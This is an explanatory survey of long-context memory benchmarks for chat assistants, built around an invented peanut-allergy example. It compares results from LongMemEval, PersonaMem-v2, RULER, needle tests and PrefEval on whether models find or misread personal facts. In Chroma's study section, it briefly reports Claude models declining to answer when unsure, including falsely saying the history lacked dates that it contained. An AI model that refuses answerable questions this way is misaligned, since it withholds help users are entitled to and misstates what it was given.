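# Long-Context Tests of Language Models: Finding and Using Personal Facts in Histories of 100,000 Tokens or More

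## What these tests ask a model to do

A long-context memory test measures whether a language model can use something a person told it long ago. The tester assembles a long record of conversations between one person and a chat assistant, puts a few facts about that person somewhere in it, and then asks a question whose right answer depends on those facts. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known tests, and *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, PersonaMem. Developers advertise models that accept hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens at once, and these tests check how much that capacity helps an assistant remember what a user has told it.

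### Tokens, windows and histories

Language models read text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three-quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the language and the model. At that rate, 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, or roughly 250 paperback pages at 300 words per page.

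A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts in one request. The window has to hold the earlier conversation, the new message and, in models that reason before replying, the reasoning. The model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so an assistant "remembers" a past conversation only if software puts all or part of it back into the window.

A history is the record of a user's past conversations, and each conversation in it is a session. Wu and colleagues divide each session into rounds, each consisting of one user message and the assistant's reply. They date the sessions, order them from oldest to newest, and date the question after the last one. The shorter standard version of their test has about 115,000 tokens in some 50 sessions. Jiang and colleagues write longer sessions, so 20 of them reach 128,000 tokens.

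How much time 100,000 tokens of chat represents depends on the user and, to a large degree, on the length of the assistant's replies. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that people had shared by public link. In its ChatGPT conversations, the average user message had 142 tokens and the average reply 1,230, so 100,000 tokens would hold about 73 rounds, or 14 conversations of average length. People may well share their longer conversations more often, in which case ordinary rounds are shorter. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median user message of 13 tokens and a typical reply of around 561, so a history of the same size would hold some 170 rounds. Someone who sends 25 messages a week would reach 100,000 tokens in about three weeks with the longer replies and seven with the shorter ones.

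The time it takes to build up a history of 100,000 tokens varies widely between users. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released the real conversations of ten people with an AI companion. The heaviest user's record has 12,627 messages over 115 days. If messages average 60 tokens, which is an assumption, that record grows by 100,000 tokens about every two weeks. Another record has 1,349 messages over 120 days and, on the same assumption, never reaches 100,000 tokens. The simulated users in *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) have histories that average 314,000 tokens and span up to 20 months, so 100,000 tokens can cover about half a year.

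### An invented example

In this invented example, a user has built up a history of 128,000 tokens with an assistant over some months. (Generated chats of that size in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) have about 144 user messages and as many replies.) Around token 20,000, the user pasted in a draft email to a colleague who was organising a team dinner and asked the assistant to make it sound warmer. The draft mentions that the user has a peanut allergy and asks the colleague to tell the restaurant. The assistant polished the email, neither of them mentioned the allergy again, and nearly everything after that is debugging and algebra. Then the user writes: "Long train ride tomorrow. What should I take as a snack?"

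For most people trail mix is a good answer. For this one it could mean a trip to hospital.

The model has to complete three steps, and it can fail at each one separately. First, it has to find the passage, a sentence or so followed by more than 100,000 tokens of code and equations, when the final message contains neither "peanut" nor "allergy". Second, it has to recognize that the passage states a lasting fact about the person now asking for a snack, even though the line addresses a colleague and appears in a text the user wanted edited. An email drafted on somebody else's behalf would look much the same. Third, it has to use the fact to change its packing advice. A model may report the allergy correctly when the user asks about it directly and still suggest peanut butter crackers a moment later.

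A model need not work through these stages separately. They are a way to classify errors, but the output alone does not show which error occurred, because each one produces a snack list with peanuts in it. A correct answer is also ambiguous, since a model that did not use the email could still suggest apples by chance.

### Controls and scoring

Testers separate these cases by running the same question with different amounts of text. In the full-history condition, the model receives all 128,000 tokens. In the evidence-only condition, which papers often call the "oracle", it receives only the relevant passages, here the email session. If the snack list is safe in the evidence-only run but includes peanuts in the full-history run, the extra text caused the failure. If both lists include peanuts, the length of the history cannot be the whole explanation, and the model either misinterpreted the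 allergy or failed to use it.

Giving the model only the email also reveals that the email matters, so the evidence-only run removes some of the interpretation as well as the search. The gap between the two conditions is therefore an upper estimate of how much the search alone lowers performance.

A third run, with no history at all, measures how often a model can answer correctly through common sense or luck. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, ran all three on 180 questions from PersonaMem-v2, a test of preferences that users reveal in passing. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right reply 21.7% of the time with no conversation, 54.4% with the full history and 70.0% with only the evidence. The histories were about 32,000 tokens long, which is short for this subject, but the surrounding text still lowered accuracy by 15.6 points. The model also missed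 30% of the questions when given little more than the relevant snippet.

Those are multiple-choice scores. The model chooses among four candidate replies, only one of which suits the user, so random guessing would score about 25%. A rough correction for guessing assumes that the model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its score is then *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, which gives *p* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By that formula, a score of 54.4% corresponds to knowing about 39% of the answers, and 70.0% to knowing 60%.

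The format needs no grader, which makes it cheap and repeatable, but it has two weaknesses. Wrong options can be so implausible that a model rejects them without seeing any history. Hayashi and Shin found that models got about half of the questions they had generated right with no conversation, twice the chance level. Jiang and colleagues threw out every question that a model could answer that way. The right option can also reveal the fact. In one PersonaMem-v2 question, the correct reply opens by naming the user's preference for synthetic skincare over Ayurvedic remedies. In the train ride example, an option could similarly begin "Since you can't eat peanuts", and a model that had overlooked the email might go back and recognise its relevance.

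Free-text answers avoid that prompt but need grading. Testers mostly use a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and either a reference answer or a short description of what a good answer contains. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and measured more than 97% agreement with human experts.

### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

The results in this part are out of date because newer models have replaced all the ones tested, but people still discuss long inputs in the terms these tests established.

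In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was high when the passage came first or last and lower when it came in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst positions, it did worse than with no passages. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so the effect appeared in inputs of a few thousand tokens.

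In November 2023, Kamradt published *Needle In A Haystack*, the test that gave the genre its name. Kamradt placed a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day inside essays by the investor Paul Graham, asked the model to retrieve it, and repeated this across a grid of input lengths and depths. The slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4 starting to miss the sentence in long inputs when it lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. The invented allergy, at token 20,000 of 128,000, is 16% of the way down, within that range. Claude 2.1 got steadily worse as the input grew towards 200,000 tokens. However, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, described a repeat with the same sentence and essays, at lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, in which GPT-4 found the sentence every time.

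In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether a good score on the needle test meant that a model could handle long inputs well. They kept a version of the test and added harder tasks: picking one needle out of many similar ones, following a chain of variable references, finding the most frequent words in a list, and answering questions from passages mixed with irrelevant ones. They ran 17 models on 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models had almost perfect needle scores but did worse on the other tasks. The researchers defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score still beat 85.6%, the score of the small Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens.

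| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Average score at 4K | Average score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1M | 16K | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3% | 65.0% |

Only about half the models stayed above the threshold at 32,000 tokens, though all of them claimed to support that length. Effective length doesn't separate a model's general ability from how well it holds up as the input grows. GPT-4 lost about 15 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens and LWM lost about 17, but GPT-4's effective length is 64,000 tokens and LWM's is less than 4,000, because LWM started below the threshold. A different threshold or set of tasks would also change a model's effective length.

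### From needles to chat histories

Leading models now typically get near-perfect scores on the simple needle test, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma also ran its own variants of the test on 18 models and found that the needle's position made no notable difference across 11 depths. By contrast, *HELMET* (2024) found that models favoured the most recent text in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The needle test is now used mainly to check new model designs. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) uses it to show near-perfect retrieval up to 128,000 tokens in a new architecture. *SATFormer* (2026) applies it to experimental models trained on 4,000-token inputs and tested on inputs of up to 32,000, and explicitly presents the results as a narrow stress test, not as evidence of general long-context ability.

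The test leaves out most of what the allergy example requires. The question repeats the needle's words, so a model can find the sentence by matching strings, and it then has nothing left to work out. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, showed that models still struggle with harder tasks. They gave models word lists of about 128,000 tokens and asked for a run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order, then made the task harder, for example by planting eight runs with a single pair out of place. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, strong models of early 2026, did well on several of the plain versions, but accuracy mostly fell sharply on the harder ones.

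Sorting words is very different from remembering a person. Some tests come closer by putting the task into a conversation. *HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia, includes one such test, MRCR, in its public ranking of models. The input is a long synthetic chat with several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the second poem about tapirs. The answer contains no information about the user.

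Wu and colleagues adapted the needle test, changing both the hidden facts and the text around them. They argued that existing dialogue tests ran to only a few thousand tokens and mostly used conversations between two humans or left out the task-oriented requests found in real assistant logs. They had a language model play a user who reveals facts while asking for something else. For example, a user asking about car insurance reveals that they have just bought a car. Human editors checked and reworded these sessions, which Wu and colleagues then inserted among unrelated ones. Jiang and colleagues likewise pad their histories with short exchanges of general-knowledge questions and programming help that reveal nothing about the user's preferences.

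Real logs give some support to building tests this long. Behnam and colleagues found that when a message to the companion depended on something earlier, the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. At the assumed 60 tokens a message, that would be about 130,000 tokens, close to the distance in the allergy example, although two very heavy users supplied 73% of the messages and probably account for much of that distance. Only 3.4% of messages in a random sample depended on something earlier. An assistant in daily use therefore also has to avoid bringing up the peanut allergy when it is irrelevant, as in an algebra question, but test questions nearly always depend on the past.

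## The view that models find personal facts but misread them

On one view, models find personal facts in long histories but misread them. A model with the email draft in its window reads the line about peanuts as wording to polish, and never concludes that the person now asking for a snack has an allergy. If this view is right, adding filler should reduce accuracy only slightly, and a bigger window should help little. The main case for the view comes from *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025), a test with the same lead author as the first PersonaMem.

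### From an invented person to 128,000 tokens

GPT-5 wrote almost everything in the test. It started with a short description of a person from PersonaHub, a public collection, and added a job, an education, relationships, beliefs, a way of speaking, and a medical and psychological background. Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 of these personas, with more than 20,000 preferences in total. Some preferences fit the stereotype of the person, some go against it, and some are neutral. Others concern health or issues people bring to therapy. To check the stereotypes, they showed the model a preference on its own, asked who would be likely to hold it, and compared the guess with the real persona.

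Each preference then became a conversation of two to six turns, and in most of these the user never states the preference. The user asks for help with an email, a translation, a social media post or a photo, and the preference is somewhere in that material. Jiang and colleagues base this design on an OpenAI report that says most people use ChatGPT as a tool. They infer that an assistant has to learn most of what it knows about a person indirectly.

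They also included cases meant to mislead the model. A user who liked vegetarian recipes takes up a fitness routine and starts asking for high-protein meals. Another asks the assistant to forget something. Users paste in messages that somebody else wrote, or pose hypothetical cases to test the chatbot. Some let slip an address, a phone number or an API key, which a responsible assistant should leave out of its suggestions.

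They built each history by joining one user's conversations, up to 32,000 tokens, and placing each change of preference after the original preference. For the long version, they added conversations about debugging code and solving math problems to reach 128,000 tokens, so three-quarters of the long history is unrelated to the user's preferences.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) reused 50 of these users for a later experiment in *Know It, Act on It*, and counted about 80 conversations per user, averaging some 415 tokens each in the original wording. The one conversation that matters for a question is therefore a little over 1% of the short history and about 0.3% of the long one.

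### Four plausible replies

Each question starts from one preference. GPT-5 wrote a request whose answer should depend on that preference, and the request comes at the very end of the history. The multiple-choice version offers four replies, each reasonable for some user. In the open version, the tested model writes its own reply, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge it.

Each question had to pass four filters. A model that had not seen the history had to be unable to answer it, the right option had to reflect the user's actual preference, no wrong option could reflect it, and the text had to be free of giveaways such as a stock opening phrase. Several GPT-5 votes decided whether a question passed each filter, and only about 30% of the questions passed all four. Jiang and colleagues kept 5,000 for the test and set aside another 20,000 for training and validation.

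Removing every question that a model can answer without the history also removes those on which its default guess happens to be right. A model that learns nothing from the history may therefore score slightly below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Hayashi and Shin's run with no history did score slightly below 25%, although with 180 questions that could also be chance.

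### What the models scored

Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: three versions of GPT-5 (Chat, mini and nano), the full and mini sizes of GPT-4.1, and the reasoning model o4-mini. Newer models have since surpassed all six.

The paper reports the models' scores inconsistently. The abstract gives a range of 37–48% for frontier models, but the results section gives 40–55% for the GPT-5 variants across both question formats. Since the GPT-5 variants are frontier models, their best score should not be higher than the group's best, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The only model with exact figures in the text is GPT-5-Chat, which scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on open answers.

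Either way, the scores are low. Corrected for guessing, a multiple-choice score of 37% means the model knew about 16% of the answers, 48% means about 31%, and 55% means 40%.

The averages over all the models and both history lengths differ a good deal by question type. The figure after each ± is the spread that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Type of preference or task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype of the user | 48.9 ± 5.7% |
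| Neutral | 41.6 ± 3.3% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0 ± 5.0% |
| Stayed the same over the history | 40.1 ± 2.7% |
| Changed during the history | 35.4 ± 10.5% |
| The user's own | 42.1 ± 4.9% |
| Somebody else's | 17.5 ± 11.7% |
| Therapy consultation | 44.7 ± 3.0% |
| Physical health and medicine | 32.9 ± 8.9% |

The models scored 16 points higher on stereotypical preferences than on those that go against stereotype. A model that relied on what each user had said would have little reason to show this gap. It suggests that the models fill in details they have not picked up about a user with what similar people usually like, and Jiang and colleagues interpret it the same way.

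The 17.5% score for other people's preferences is the figure in the table that best supports the misreading view. A model that missed the passage would have to guess and should score about 25%. A model that scores lower has probably found the passage and mistaken a friend's preference for the user's. This evidence is weak, though, because the 11.7-point spread is wide enough to include guessing, and the filter against blind answers also lowers the score expected from guessing.

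### A small model with 2,000 tokens of notes

If models find personal facts but misread them, training them to interpret those facts should help. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on 18,000 of their questions, none of which involved a persona from the test. The model first learned from example answers for 300 steps. It then went through about 500 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to the same question (eight here), each answer gets a reward, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Four-fifths of the questions were multiple choice, and the answer key determined the reward. The rest were open-ended, and three GPT-5-Chat judges scored the answers.

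With histories of up to 32,000 tokens, the trained model scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on open answers, about 8 and 10 points above GPT-5-Chat. Jiang and colleagues present this as a small model beating GPT-5, but they name GPT-5-mini, not GPT-5-Chat, as one of the leaders on the test. If GPT-5-mini scored the 55% at the top of their range, the small model is roughly level with it.

The question format used in training also accounts for some of the gain. A version trained only on multiple choice scored 13.1 points lower on open questions than the version trained on both. A version trained only on open questions scored 18.2 points lower on multiple choice, and 3.7 points lower even on open questions. The proposed explanation is that the answer key gives a steadier reward than the judges do.

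They also trained a variant that never sees the whole history at once. It works in these steps:

1. Software cuts the 32,000-token history into chunks of at most 5,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the first chunk and writes notes about the user, in ordinary prose, of at most 2,048 tokens.
3. For each later chunk, it reads the chunk together with its current notes and rewrites the notes.
4. When the chunks run out, it answers the user's question from the notes alone.

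In symbols, *M*ᵢ = *f*(*C*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ₋₁), where *f* is the model, *C*ᵢ is the *i*-th chunk, and *M*ᵢ is the notes after the model has read that chunk. The answer is *f*(*M*ₜ, *q*), where *M*ₜ is the final notes and *q* is the question. The model writes the notes before it sees the question, so it must decide while reading an email draft whether a detail is worth keeping. One sample of its notes records that the user likes spring walks by a river but avoids grassy places because of a mild pollen allergy.

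This variant scored highest, with 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on open answers. Jiang and colleagues report a 16-fold saving because the model answers from 2,000 tokens instead of 32,000. That figure leaves out the tokens read while writing the notes. The model reads the entire history once and the notes up to eight times, as much as 48,000 tokens in total. The method therefore saves tokens only from the second question about the same user.

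If models find personal facts but misread them, better notes should improve their answers, because writing notes requires interpreting the facts. But with notes, the model also has 30,000 fewer tokens of other text to read when it answers, so we would expect the same improvement if the length of the text caused the errors.

### Why Jiang and colleagues blame reasoning

Jiang and colleagues base their argument mainly on one comparison. They removed the conversations that had nothing to do with the user from the long histories, which cut the input from 128,000 tokens to 32,000. Accuracy did not improve significantly. If the models had been losing facts in the long input, removing three-quarters of it should have helped. They conclude that the models could find the facts even in the full histories but lacked the ability to interpret them.

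Proponents of this view cite two more findings. The top-ranked models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, are strong reasoners, and training a small model to reason over the histories put it ahead of GPT-5-Chat. They conclude that the field should move on from needle tests to finer measurements of personalization.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that the models could find the facts because removing the filler did not help. The shortened histories still contained many other conversations about the user. For each of their 50 users, Feng and colleagues counted about 44 conversations on preferences other than the 20 they were testing, another 12 or so in which the user asks the assistant to forget something, and three or four with sensitive details. Of the preferences they sampled from PersonaMem-v2, 81.7% also had a later entry in the original data that updated them or asked the assistant to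 forget them. A fact can be hard to find among some 80 such conversations even without filler. Whether code and mathematics are harmless filler is a separate question, but if they are, equal scores at the two lengths do not show that the models could find the facts.

An evidence-only run would have settled much of this, but Jiang and colleagues did not report one. Hayashi and Shin later did, using histories about as long as those in the short condition of PersonaMem-v2. After correction for guessing, Claude Opus 5.5 missed about 61 of every 100 questions when it had the whole history. When it had only the relevant passage, it answered about 21 of those 61 correctly and still missed the other 40. This suggests that misreading accounts for roughly two-thirds of the failures, though some of these may be due to faulty questions. With a sample of 180, all of these numbers could easily be off by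 five points.

Low scores can also make a loss hard to detect. Length can only take away answers that a model could give without guessing from the short history, and GPT-5-Chat, which scored 45.6%, could do that for about 27% of the questions. If 96,000 tokens of filler made it lose one in ten of those answers, its score would drop by about 2 points, roughly the smallest difference that 5,000 questions can reliably show. The same one-in-ten loss would lower the score by nearly 7 points for a model that could answer 90% of the questions without guessing. The lack of improvement rules out a drastic effect, such as the filler making the models lose a third of these answers, but not a moderate one.

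The reasoning models, which lead the ranking, write out a train of thought before they reply. This lets them work out what a remark implies, but it also lets them go back over the history and list what they know about the user. Their lead could therefore come from better interpretation or better search, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell which.

All six models also came from one developer, and the flat result may not carry over to weaker models. On the first PersonaMem, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, measured a drop for Qwen2.5-7B from 42.2% at 32,000 tokens to 20.7% at 128,000, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemFold*, found drops of 24 points or more in three small open models.

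### Asking for the fact directly

A model that finds a fact and misreads it should behave in a recognisable way. It should be able to report the fact when somebody asks for it, or at least do so much more often than it acts on it. PersonaMem-v2 has no questions that ask for a fact outright, so Feng and colleagues added them. (Their opening illustration is, as it happens, a peanut allergy in an email that the user wants polished, followed some time later by a recommendation of pad thai with crushed peanuts.)

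They tested 20 preferences from each of 50 users, using three versions of the conversation that reveals each preference. In the original, the preference comes up in passing. GPT-5 wrote one version in which the user states it outright and another in which it shows only in what the user does and asks for. The rest of the history was the same across versions, and each full history was roughly 28,000 to 33,000 tokens long. They also removed any later updates or requests to forget that affected the 1,000 preferences.

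Each preference then got two tests in separate sessions. The direct test is a question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The indirect test is a request that the fact should influence but that does not mention it, such as one for a spring picnic plan. The model passes the indirect test if a GPT-5 judge finds that its reply takes the fact into account in a way that a reply written without any history does not. Without a history, no model passed more than 3% of the direct questions, so the floor for this test is close to zero, compared with around 25% for PersonaMem-v2.

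The first three columns of figures give the share of direct questions that each model answered correctly with the whole history in its window. The last column gives the share of indirect tests that each model passed.

| Model | Direct: fact stated outright | Direct: fact mentioned in passing | Direct: fact shown in behaviour | Indirect: fact mentioned in passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
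| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | 42.7% |

The column for facts stated outright supports the misreading view. Three of the four models found a plain statement almost every time in about 28,000 tokens of one person's chats. With the original conversations in place, recall fell to between 9% and 56%. The history was almost the same length, but the user revealed the fact in a different way.

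The rest of the table gives this view less support. When asked only to state a fact, even the two best models failed on around half of the facts that came up in passing. A failure to apply facts they had found would not explain these errors. Either the models did not find the passage, or they found it and did not see that it contained a fact about the user, and a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't show which.

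Nor does the pattern fit "reasoning" very well as a name for the problem. Working out an allergy from sneezing, blossom and a request for tablets that do not cause drowsiness takes more inference than reading it off a side remark. Yet Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 80% of the facts that showed only in behaviour and 49% of the ones mentioned in passing. Feng and colleagues explain this by what the conversations are about. When the fact shows in behaviour, the whole conversation turns on closely related matters, whereas a side remark never becomes the topic and gives the model little reason to flag it. On that account the models lack something closer to attention than to logic. (It may also matter that the side remarks share fewer words with the question.)

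The models did worst on health facts. When the user mentioned one in passing, as in the peanut line in the email draft, Claude 4.6 Sonnet could report it 21.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash 25.3%. Both could report it 98.8% of the time when the user stated it outright.

Some of these misses are understandable. One of the original PersonaMem-v2 conversations is supposed to reveal a pollen allergy, and in the excerpt that Feng and colleagues print, the user talks about staying in the house and taking a pipe outside only on cooler evenings. A careful human reader might well not infer hay fever from that. GPT-5 invented the preference first and then wrote the conversation to hint at it, so it had the answer that a reader has to guess. The successor test, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), instead uses the real social-media activity of 200 people over 30 days, with an average of more than 4,000 events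 per user. But almost 64% of those events are posts that the user skipped, which are weak evidence of the user's taste.

The last column of the table also needs care, because GPT-4o-mini seemed to act on 14.4% of the facts mentioned in passing but could report only 9.1% of them. At least some of the replies that passed must have suited the user by luck.

### When the model has the right passage in front of it

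Feng and colleagues also did something close to an evidence-only run, but on a retrieval system rather than on models given the whole history. The system, Mem0, extracts short facts from each conversation, stores them, and passes the ones that seem relevant to GPT-4o-mini. In 722 cases, the system had answered the direct question correctly but then ignored the fact in its advice. For each case, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the original conversation and let it try again. If it still failed, they told it the preference in one plain sentence.

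For facts mentioned in passing, there were 168 such cases. Giving the model the right conversation fixed 11.3% of them, and giving it the fact in a plain sentence fixed another 69.6%. In the remaining 19.0%, the model did not use the fact even when it was stated plainly. For facts that the user had stated outright, giving the model the right conversation fixed 48.7% of the failures, so failure to find that conversation was the largest single cause.

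This is the most direct evidence so far for the misreading view, because for most of the facts mentioned in passing, GPT-4o-mini had the passage and could not extract the fact. But GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is the weakest model in the table above by a clear margin. The sample also leaves out every fact that Mem0 could not report, about 69% of those mentioned in passing, and nobody has traced what happened to those missing facts.

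A much newer model shows a similar, smaller effect. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models make the decisions that a particular person would make. Gemini-3.8-Flash answered 64.9% of the benchmark's 673 items correctly when given memories chosen by a retrieval system. Adding a description of the person raised its score to 77.7%, and the description alone gave 73.0%. The description probably contains information missing from the selected memories, so misreading could account for at most the 12.8-point gain. Even with both the description and the memories, the model got more than a fifth of the items wrong.

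*Towards Root Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for implicit personal facts. The best retrieval method reached 43.4%, while a method that first writes the user's habits as rules, each with supporting evidence, reached 55.2%. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max also did much better than the retrieval methods when they were given all the memories, but they too had trouble using them well.

Apart from Hayashi and Shin's, the 2026 studies that run PersonaMem-v2 itself tend to use small or older models. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used its implicit preferences to test a new memory method on open models of four to seven billion parameters. The largest run is in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put all 5,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4.1-mini with 32,000-token histories. Seven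 memory systems searched the histories, and scores ranged from 38.7% to 53.3%.

If the misreading view is right, systems that interpret the history in advance by writing a profile of the user should do better here than systems that only look up passages. The two best systems in that run write profiles, but so do the two worst. The simple method that Bao and colleagues propose came third, with 49.6%. It cuts the raw history into pieces of 256 tokens and gives the model the 15 that best match the question.

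With the same search software and model, that simple method scored 89.9% on LongMemEval, where the histories are more than three times as long but the user has mostly stated the facts explicitly. The two scores are not on the same scale, since LongMemEval asks for free-text answers and PersonaMem-v2 offers four options. But guessing can only raise the multiple-choice score, and after correcting for it, GPT-4.1-mini's score was about a third.

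## The view that models lose facts as the history grows

The rival view is that models fail because the history is long. On this view, a model that receives only the email draft would connect the peanut allergy with the request for a snack, but the allergy would stop affecting the answer if 100,000 tokens of debugging and algebra surrounded the email. If that is right, accuracy should fall as testers add text around the same fact and question, even when the user has stated the fact outright.

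Several tests make this comparison, and in all of them accuracy falls as the input grows. The size of the drop varies a lot, partly because the tests differ in what else changes with the length.

### How LongMemEval builds a history

Wu and colleagues started from a list of 164 attributes of a person's life, such as commuting, pets and recent illnesses. For each attribute, Llama 3 70B wrote a long passage of invented personal facts and proposed questions about them. Most of the questions were poor, so human experts kept only about one in twenty and rewrote those. They also split each answer into the separate statements a model would need to reach it.

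Each statement then got its own simulated session of at most ten rounds, and the editors ended up rewording about 70% of these.

The 500 questions cover five abilities. Information extraction means recalling a detail from one session, whether the user or the assistant supplied it. Multi-session reasoning means combining facts from two to six sessions. Knowledge updates require the model to give the current version of a fact after the user's situation has changed. Temporal reasoning depends on the dates of the sessions or on times that the user mentions. For abstention, Wu and colleagues rewrote 30 questions to include a false premise, and the right answer is that the user never said it.

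The questions most like the train ride question ask for advice suited to the user's preferences. They make up only 30 of the 500 questions, going by the counts in *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and Chroma's study. Most of the others ask for a fact directly, so a model can get a high overall score and still give poor advice.

To assemble a history, software draws filler sessions at random and shuffles the evidence sessions in among them. A quarter of the filler comes from ShareGPT, a public collection of real chats, and a quarter from UltraChat, a collection of generated ones. The other half is simulated sessions in which the user talks about attributes that don't conflict with the evidence. The evidence can therefore stay the same while the history grows to any length. The S version uses the standard histories of about 115,000 tokens. Histories in the M version have 500 sessions and about 1.5 million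 tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold.

### The original gap, from 2024

The first results are now history. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions when it received only the evidence sessions and 60.6% when it received the whole S history. That is a net loss of 132 questions out of 500. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 71.0% to 45.4%, so a larger model did not necessarily hold on to more. (Wu and colleagues describe the losses as 30% to 60%, which is relative to the evidence-only score. GPT-4o's loss of 26 points is 30% of 87.)

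In another test, the models were told to write down the relevant information before answering. GPT-4o then scored 92.4% with the evidence alone and 64.0% with the full history. Both scores were slightly higher than without notes, and the gap between them was about the same.

A side experiment gives a rough idea of how GPT-4o handles shorter histories. For 97 of the questions, the researchers made histories of three to six sessions, about a tenth as long as S. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly with the history in its context window. Annotators then typed the same sessions one by one into ChatGPT, also running GPT-4o, and relied on its memory feature. The score was 57.7%. ChatGPT usually recorded the fact at first, then altered it when it later compressed its notes. The software around the model can therefore lose a fact before the history is long enough to cause problems for the model itself.

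### Chroma's focused and full inputs

In July 2025 Chroma used LongMemEval to test 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. It kept the questions on updates, dates and multiple sessions, then removed 38 that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, which left 306. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full input, the usual history of about 113,000 tokens, and once with a focused input of about 300 tokens that held only the parts needed for the answer. The focused input required reasoning but no searching.

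All the models did significantly better on the focused input. Letting them reason before answering raised the scores on both inputs, but a gap remained even for the latest models.

The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when they were unsure. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The answer is six, and both dates are in the history, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined so often that they scored below older Claude models on the full input. A refusal and a wrong guess count the same here, though in the allergy example, asking whether the user has any allergies would be far less dangerous than suggesting trail mix.

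The comparison probably overstates how much a longer history hurts a model's use of a single remark. The focused inputs are much more condensed than the evidence-only sessions of Wu and colleagues, which include all the small talk around a fact, so they leave the model even less to interpret. The selection also leaves out every question that depends on one session. Most of the remaining questions require the model to collect facts from several places, which is harder in a long text for separate reasons.

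Chroma supported the result with simpler tasks. In its needle tests, it kept the needle and the question fixed and varied only the amount of filler, testing eight lengths. Accuracy fell as the input grew, though it is disputed whether length alone causes this or whether the similar-looking statements in a longer text do. Another task, which required no searching or interpretation, was to copy a run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. The runs had from 25 to 10,000 words, and all the models copied the longer ones less accurately. Because a longer run also requires a longer copy, the errors may come as much from writing a long text as from reading one.

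Chroma does not explain why models get worse. The company makes search software for AI applications, so the finding suits its business, but it published the code so that others can repeat the tests.

### PrefEval: a preference at the start, a request at the end

Most questions in LongMemEval ask the model to state a fact from the history. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models act on such a fact. Its test, PrefEval, pairs 1,000 preferences with later requests on 20 everyday topics. Each preference is written in three forms, for 3,000 pairs in total. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the other two, the user either reveals it by turning down some of the assistant's suggestions or mentions it in a conversation about something else.

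The preference comes first and the request last, separated by up to about 103,000 tokens of real conversations that other people had with chatbots. Only the distance between the preference and the request changes.

The test uses requests for which an ordinary answer would break the user's preference. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. A model that ignores the preference will therefore score close to zero, and luck matters much less than in a test with four options. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the replies, and a manual check of 200 judgments found an error rate of 5%.

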